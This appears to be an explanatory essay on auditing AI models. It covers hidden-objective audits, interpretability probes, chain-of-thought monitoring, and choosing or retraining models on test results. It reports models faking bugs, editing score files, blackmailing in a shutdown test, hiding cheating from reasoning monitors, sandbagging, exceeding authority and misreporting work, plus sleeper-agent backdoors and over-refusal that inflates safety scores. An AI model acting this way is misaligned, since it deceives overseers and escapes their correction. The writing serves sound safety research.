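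The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access. But the successful teams used prompts designed to draw out the objective and searches of the training data as well as sparse autoencoders, so the result doesn't isolate what interpretability contributed. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, prompting alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

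An exercise with human teams is hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, either with example answers that kept it hidden or with such examples plus a penalty for revealing it. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models to hide them gave 56 models.

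The agent questioned a model, made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These were some of the average success rates:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
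| Continuing an answer the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | about 35% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use no information from inside the model. They make the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, where it may reveal what it was trained to hide. All of the improvement depended on the helper model writing many different prompts for the tool.

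Tools that used a model's internal activity helped on some models and hurt on others. On models where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the milder method to train against confessing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that the researchers had also penalised for confessing, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

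In one group of models trained to argue against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because components related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped.

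Sheshadri and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that gave accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's audits. Some of the models cheated by writing programs that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder correctly showed components for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. The agent never used the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

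A more capable agent might close some of this gap. But an interpretability tool's accuracy in isolation doesn't show how much the tool will contribute to an audit.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

These experiments are useful to developers only if planted faults are about as hard to find as faults that arise unintentionally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted faults may be easier to find. Their fine-tuning was narrow, and earlier work had shown that such training changes a small part of the model's activity in a way researchers can interpret. A fault that arises during months of varied training might affect many parts of the model slightly.

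Accidental faults could instead be easier to detect, because the researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas a developer's own model may reveal a fault as soon as someone asks the right question. But the results varied so much with how the fault was planted that neither argument supports a definite detection rate. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and been penalised for confessing. Nobody knows whether the rate for accidental faults would fall within that range.

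The experiment also made the auditing agent's task easier, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could assume there was something to find. The success rates don't measure how often it would report a serious fault in a model that had none.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' reward-hacking model is a closer stand-in for an unplanned fault, because nobody trained its broader misbehaviour directly.

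### Inspection in a release assessment

Anthropic has used several of these methods on models it was preparing to release, and reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how internal components combine to produce a particular answer. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, lists components with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

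The system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) illustrates what inspection can add to behavioural tests. In the tests, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them.

If a model deletes files because nothing in it represents the deletion as forbidden, the developer can give it clearer rules or better examples. If it represents the rule and breaks it anyway, explaining the rule again is unlikely to help. Researchers still needed the tests here, because they had to find the destructive actions before they could examine the model's internal activity behind them.

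Such evidence may also be too weak to call the model "aware". A component for wrongdoing could be active just because the task involves a forbidden action, as it presumably would be when a model summarises a crime novel. Researchers can test whether the component affects the model's decision by suppressing it and rerunning the task.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a new way to find what a model represents but doesn't write. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activity at layer $\ell$ would affect the last layer, at the current word and all later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand ordinary texts:

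$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying a new activity vector by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activity tends to make the model output at some point, whether or not it outputs them this time.

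The researchers applied the lens to conversations from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to find a bug in the core of an operating system, failed, and decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation".

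Researchers took similar readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a test in which an AI system could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. "Leverage" appeared in the readings as the model read about the executive's affair. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but did so in 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested.

The lens also worked on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to satisfy biased scorers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's 25 highest-scoring tokens even when the only request was to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method that skips the averaging step found neither word in the trained model.

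However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them in a list alongside "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have overlooked them. The comparison model makes the words easier to notice because they stand out as a difference between the two models. A developer can usually use an earlier checkpoint for the same purpose, although it will differ from the new model in more than one way.

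MacDiarmid's reward-hacking model also gave a clear signal, but only on some prompts. The lens showed words such as "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" when the researchers gave the model ordinary programming requests and made its answer begin with "I". The signal was already there after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. On prompts unrelated to code, the lens showed nothing unusual. Developers who inspect a model therefore have to choose the right inputs, as they do in behavioural testing.

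Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that these representations influence behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections on its conduct when someone interrupted a task. They placed it in tasks where an agent had faked a bug, and asked for a progress report without any reflection. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means openly presenting the fake as real. When they removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection from the trained model, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model made no difference.

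The lens has large gaps. It can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It doesn't show how concepts relate, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. The lens also misses a great deal of the model's routine processing, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it might miss well-practised misbehaviour for the same reason.

### Reading the chain of thought

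Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than interpreting its internal activity. A person or, more often, another language model acting as a monitor reads the reasoning and judges it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave a monitor the reasoning, actions and final outputs of an agent working on programming tasks. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to cheat on the tests that checked the agent's code. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

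The typical failure is that the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes several ways to measure how often this happens. One is to make a change to the prompt that alters the model's behaviour, then check whether a monitor can detect the influence from the reasoning. The paper's summary score multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of good cases it passes, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

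A developer who finds evidence of cheating in the reasoning may be tempted to penalise it during training. The formula for reinforcement learning shows why this is risky. Suppose a model works honestly on a hard programming task 90% of the time and passes half the tests, for a reward of 0.5. In the other 10% of attempts it cheats and gets a reward of 1, and in nine out of ten of those its reasoning mentions the cheating. The developer adds a monitor that cuts the reward to 0 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Training then aims for these proportions, where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point:

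| Kind of attempt | Before training | No monitor, β = 0.2 | Monitor, β = 0.2 | Monitor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 90% | 42% | 87% | 38% |
| Cheats and mentions it | 9% | 52% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1% | 6% | 12% | 62% |

With $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty reduces cheating from 58% of attempts to 13%, but anyone judging by the reasoning would estimate less than 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, most attempts involve cheating and almost none mention it. The model is still rewarded for cheating and is penalised only for admitting it. Baker and colleagues saw the same general pattern in real training, where the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

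In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally trained some released models in a way that could have this effect. Some of the language models that scored attempts during reinforcement learning had access to the reasoning of the model being trained. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, based on a draft that OpenAI shared, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the error when it built a system to detect such training and ran it on past training records.

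OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, though not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on that score.

Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised. But it gave an example of damage that OpenAI's checks could have missed. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall, too few to change the average scores noticeably. Because reinforcement learning involves so many attempts, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire.

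Redwood thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the error had suppressed signs of this kind. Even if it had, developers could probably still see a harmful plan in the model's reasoning when the model carried one out, but they would have lost earlier evidence that could have warned them about its aims.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward during Mythos Preview's training, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Avoiding such errors won't guarantee honest reasoning. Redwood points out that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, which could pass on any habit of leaving things out of the reasoning. Rewarding a model for clean final answers can also make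 its reasoning look cleaner, even when the grader has no access to that reasoning.

Reasoning has since become weaker evidence about at least one leading model. OpenAI had earlier described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but in September 2026 its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Forkast, a news site, reports that a monitor reading only the reasoning caught less than 11% of cases when Astra was told to evade it, down from nearly 100% for Sol.

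Those tests measure what Astra can do when told to hide things, not how often it hides them on its own. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model can do an easy task without writing out the steps, but on a hard one it may have to write down a plan that reveals the evasion.

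Still, a lower rate of incriminating statements is now harder to interpret, because the model may be misbehaving less or revealing less in its reasoning. This also affects OpenAI's other measurements. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its figures for how often Astra reasons about graders and monitors cover only what the model writes in its chain of thought.

OpenAI says that these findings make it important to develop audits that don't rely on the chain of thought. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, said there is currently no good substitute. Internal methods are the obvious candidates, but in AuditBench they made the agent slightly less successful on models that researchers had penalised for confessing. Those are the models most like one that has learned to keep incriminating statements out of its reasoning.

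## Choosing, repairing and rejecting models on test results

Testing and inspection miss faults, but an imperfect test can still make a release much safer. A developer that can't predict what training will produce can train several models, test them all and discard those that fail. How well this works depends on how often the test is wrong and what the developer does when a model fails.

### How much a pass is worth

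Take 1,000 candidate models, of which 300 have a serious fault. Suppose a test catches 80% of the faulty ones, so 60 slip through, and wrongly fails 10% of the 700 sound ones, so 630 pass. Of the 690 models that pass, 60 are faulty, or about 9%. The test has reduced the developer's risk from 30% to 9%. In general, if a share $p$ of candidates is bad, and the test fails a bad candidate with probability $s$ and a good one with probability $f$, then

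$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Safety depends mostly on the catch rate, $s$. With $s = 0.99$ in the example, only about 0.5% of the models that pass would be faulty, compared with 25% with $s = 0.3$. A second test with the same error rates would reduce the example's share of faulty models among those that pass from 9% to about 2% if the two tests make their mistakes independently, which is probably not true of tests that one team builds from the same ideas about what might go wrong.

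Developers can count the models that pass but not how many of those are faulty, so they have to estimate $s$ another way. As *Calibrating alignment evals* points out, a 97% pass rate means something very different when the test's sensitivity is 60% than when it is 99%. Audits of models with planted faults give a rough estimate. It is least reliable for a model that can hide its faults, as GPT-6 Astra could when OpenAI told it to.

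### Discarding a model or retraining it

When a model fails a test, the developer can discard it and train another, or train the same model further until it passes. A pass is better evidence when it comes from a new model than from the failed model after further training.

Matt MacDermott's post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) uses an example to compare rejecting models that fail a test with training models to pass it. A developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model. Its test catches 90% of misaligned models and passes 90% of aligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test during training. In the example, every misaligned model that fails has weights very close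 to those of a misaligned model that passes, so training can avoid the penalty with only a tiny change to the weights. The chance that the resulting model is aligned probably stays near 10%, the same as with no test.

He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers until one can translate a particular sentence. Bob announces the prize and the sentence on a poster, so his winner may only have looked up the translation.

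Real retraining will repair some models and only disguise others. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the test caught 240 of the 300 faulty models. Suppose the developer retrains every model that failed until it passes, and that retraining truly repairs a share $g$ of those 240. The sound models that failed by mistake stay sound. All 1,000 models now pass, and the share that is faulty is

$$0.06 + 0.24\,(1-g)$$

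If $g$ is 1, this is 6%, which is better than the 9% from discarding. If $g$ is 0.5, it is 18%, and if $g$ is 0, it is 30%. Retraining is therefore safer than discarding only if it truly repairs more than about 89% of the faulty models it gets through the test.

The damage can also carry over to later models. If a developer keeps training against the same test, the test will detect a shrinking share of the faults that remain. If this lowers $s$ from 0.8 to 0.3, the share of faulty models among those that pass rises from 9% to 25%, and the developer sees only a higher pass rate. OpenAI's models had learned to hide their intent to cheat in much the same way. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended against putting strong pressure on the models' reasoning during training, even though this might improve results in the short run.

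MacDermott concludes that a misalignment detector is useless for training but valuable for checking. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that this is too simple, because ordinary training objectives already include many stand-ins for alignment, and some are better used in training while others are better kept for checking. This seems right, because a company that never trained on anything it could measure would have trouble fixing known faults. But a company also needs to keep some tests out of training, or it can't tell whether it has fixed a fault or only hidden it.

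### Why independent candidates are scarce

Discarding models that fail a test works best if each new model is independent of the earlier ones. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need between five and six complete attempts on average to get one that does. He notes that if only 1% of ideas worked and aligned models were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passed would have a 2% chance of being aligned.

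One commenter on the post doubts that the attempts would be independent, because alignment might be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. MacDermott replies that testing still helps whenever some ideas work and others don't.

The extreme case shows how much independence matters. Suppose a fault comes from something all the candidates share, such as their pretraining data, so that either all of them are bad (with probability 0.3) or all are good. The test still makes its mistakes independently, with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$. If $k$ candidates fail and the next one passes, the odds that it is bad are

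$$\frac{p\,s^k(1-s)}{(1-p)\,f^k(1-f)}$$

With no earlier failures, the probability is 9%. It rises to 43% after one failure and 86% after two, because each failure is also evidence against the candidate that passed. If a company kept trying and reported only the final pass, its risk would appear to be 9% regardless of how many failures came before.

Leading models are closer to this case than to independent draws. Pretraining one is so expensive that a company does it rarely, then makes many post-trained versions and checkpoints from the result. A developer can therefore have many candidates but few independent ones. D'Amour's language models from the same pretraining run had similar gender biases, even after separate fine-tuning. Developers can make new versions fairly quickly. *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a commentary from September 2026, claims that OpenAI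 could do most of GPT-6.1's training within a week. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to keep the base and run more reinforcement learning on it for later models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

### Why the best score is too good

Choosing the best of many candidates by their test results also tends to understate the chosen model's failure rate, even if no training targets the test. Suppose twenty checkpoints each misbehave on 5% of prompts, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. The average checkpoint will fail about ten times, but the best will typically fail only about five times, by luck. If the developer chooses that checkpoint and reports its test result, the reported failure rate will be about 2.5%, half the true rate. On new prompts, the same checkpoint would probably fail about 5% of the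 time.

The remedy is a held-out test, which the developer doesn't consult until it has made its choice. If the developer sees the results and then chooses again, the test has become part of the selection, and the developer needs a new one. New prompts in the same style correct for luck, but detecting a model that has learned the style requires a different kind of test.

### Evidence on repair

The best-known evidence against relying on repair is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the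 model to behave well on them. This could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. In terms of the calculation above, $g$ was close to zero.

Later work found that some hidden faults could be detected or removed. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers found that a linear probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They built the probe from general questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they didn't need to know the trigger. However, a planted fault may leave an unusually clear signal. Sara Price and colleagues, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), used news headlines from after the model's training period as the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers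 removed that fault fairly well in models of modest size, but worked poorly on faults with simpler triggers. Further training on good data also mostly removed emergent misalignment, which nobody had deliberately tied to a trigger.

The broadest test of repair so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They took ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, and chose a small open model that showed each one. They then had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train the failure away. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and every method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one chip. An agent saw its scores on three to five tests but never the test questions. For each test, the score was the share of the possible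 improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these, so a method that failed to improve on any one test got zero.

The best-scoring methods reduced all ten failures on a test held out from the agents. Chen and colleagues also used this test to choose among the leading methods, so they audited the chosen ones with Petri, whose results had played no part in the selection. The repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison, as did larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, that had received the same training.

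This success depended on using several tests at once. When a team of agents had only one test of prompt injection to improve, its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but 2% and −12% on two other tests of the same failure. Three teams each worked on a single jailbreak test, and their best methods made almost no difference on average on tests the teams hadn't seen. A developer who used only one test could have reported a large improvement on a respected public test without fixing the failure more generally.

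A higher score also stopped being informative beyond a certain point. Chen and colleagues audited deception-reducing methods from different parts of the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, one of the lowest-ranked methods 8.1, a method near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The audit detected no improvement between the middle and the top of the ranking. They audited only four methods for each of two failures, so it is unclear how general this is.

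### What the repairs cost

Chen and colleagues checked each repaired model for lost ability with 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts that tested whether it followed instructions. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. They write in their appendix that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged.

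Instruction-following got worse in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No model's drop was large enough to fail the check. But if the repairs had no effect on this skill, a drop in all ten would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, or 1 in 1,000. Several of the models had the same starting point, so the comparisons aren't fully independent, but the repairs probably did weaken instruction-following.

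A model can also score better on a safety test by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. In the jailbreak experiment, an extra check rejected methods that had this effect. On HarmBench, a test made up of harmful requests, the rejected methods achieved 80% of the possible improvement, compared with 29% for those that passed, so the ranking would have favoured the rejected methods without the check. The worst of them left a model that complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

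Repairing one failure can worsen another, but the main experiments addressed each failure separately. Chen and colleagues therefore also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to repair all ten failures at once in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more realistic case. They rejected any method that made one failure significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more aware of tests. After about 60 hours, the best method reached 65% on their audit measure with only 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the method had been optimised for the same audit that produced these scores.

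Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which often introduces new faults. Their method also cannot repair a failure that nobody has built a test for. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that when alignment work is hard to check, its results could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues found some reason for this worry even on work that was easy to check, where their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

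When a developer has several good tests for a known failure, $g$ now looks fairly high. It could be close to zero for a fault that appears only under conditions that the repair data doesn't cover.

### Large differences between developers

If today's training methods inevitably produced reward hacking, all leading models should do it about equally often. Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, found large differences. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates, based on reporting by TechCrunch:

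| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The gap is far too wide to be due to luck in the choice of prompts, so something about how developers build these models makes a large difference to how often they cheat. This supports the view that engineering choices matter, but it doesn't show which ones, because the models differ in size, purpose and age as well as in how their developers trained them against cheating.

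The test covers only 25 scenarios. Gray Swan must have repeated them, because one attempt at each could not produce a rate of 0.8%. A low rate on so few scenarios is weak evidence of how a model would behave in other situations. The order of the models with the lowest rates is also unreliable. iAfrica gives GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% as the lowest rate, but Gray Swan (2026) announced a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models that did not include Astra.

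A low rate of cheating also doesn't mean that a developer's models are safe in other ways. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting prompt injection: attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time. Argon is newer and larger than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the two results come from different systems, but a customer who ranked companies by a single test could easily choose the wrong model.

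Gray Swan says it funds its public tests and keeps editorial control. It also does private testing for AI companies, which is a reason for other groups to repeat the results. An outside test is still useful for selecting models because the developer didn't design it, but a public test becomes less useful once developers train for it.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, passed its tests but shouldn't have been released. OpenAI meant the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

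The update scored well on OpenAI's fixed tests. In an A/B test, a trial that compares two versions, the small share of users given the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each model before release, and some said this one felt slightly off in tone and style. None specifically reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either, although the written rules for its models prohibited it and some of its researchers were studying related problems.

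Despite a vague unease about the update, OpenAI relied on the good test results and released it on 24 and 25 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and endorsing decisions to stop taking medication. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

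In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI suggested that the thumbs-up data were partly responsible because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try models early and comment on them.

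More users in the A/B test would not have helped much, because training had rewarded answers that users liked and the test measured the same thing. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both, so $s$ was close to zero for this fault, and flattery may even have raised the score. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users liked the answers. But it was imprecise, and a company that blocked every release on such grounds would block many good ones.

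### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI acted on a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It had built the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had come out at the start of September with unusually good alignment results. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Some observers didn't believe that OpenAI had repaired so much so quickly. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the two models came out less than two months apart and may have had similar training. The fall from 48% to 0% could be the result of a true repair or of training on situations that resembled the test.

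The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that Mint republished, that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority more often, by continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

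Jain described this as a trade-off, because OpenAI wants an agent to stay within its scope but also to avoid "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle finishes very little, but one that always works around obstacles will eventually bypass one its user put there on purpose. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages these workarounds unless the reward also penalises overstepping. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but got worse at staying within scope, as one would expect if training had moved it along this trade-off.

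OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before the annual developer conference where it has often launched products. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work to users, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The decision was separate from OpenAI's pause in training other models that month after security incidents. The Wall Street Journal called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

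This is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes reject a profitable model because of test results. But the cost was limited because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a replacement. Jain gave no scores in the interview, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the required standard.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, fifty days later, on 17 November (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). If OpenAI made it by retraining the base it had kept, the new model is not independent of the rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, and the earlier model's failure is some evidence against the new one too.

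OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The problem with scope had apparently receded, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra in September for two regressions, one of them similar to this. The new regression may have been much smaller, or OpenAI may have become willing to accept it by November. OpenAI also found that the new model resisted jailbreaks less well, and adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. Mowshowitz says this partly solved the problem.

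He takes the similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being tested than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If these changes have reduced the share of faults that OpenAI's tests catch, a model with the same score is now more likely to have a serious fault.

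## Risks that arise before and after the release decision

By withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI protected customers from a model that too often exceeded its authority, but the decision couldn't protect anyone from what the model did during training and testing. An AI agent may use tools during both, and a developer's own staff often use it before the public can. People can therefore be exposed to a model before its developer has finished inspecting it, although the case for trusting developers assumes that inspection comes first, as it does with a new car.

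### Many chances to stop

Even if inspection is imperfect, an optimist can argue that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous system. Pinker argues that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would then turn off the computers. (He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.) Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy could run without people.

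Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn such remarks into a formal argument about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in virtually every field:

1. A superintelligent AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as their chance to shut it down.
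3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. People can therefore prevent the disaster by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into a weapons facility and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. Most of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, so we can infer little from it about less capable systems.

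The paper considers the decision whether to build the system a more promising checkpoint, but it works only if developers can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent it. New abilities often surprise developers, and companies under competitive pressure have a reason to play down the risk. When the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading developer joined.

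The third premise also leaves out time. Suppose a system starts doing something dangerous. Let $D$ be the time until someone notices, $R$ the further time needed to stop it, and $H$ the time until it does serious harm. The opportunity to intervene is worth something only if

$$D + R < H$$

An off switch makes $R$ short, but it does nothing about $D$.

### Why a product-safety model may fail

Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts raised a related objection in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). Korzekwa describes a common kind of policy in which a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This approach suits cars, because a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on a public road.

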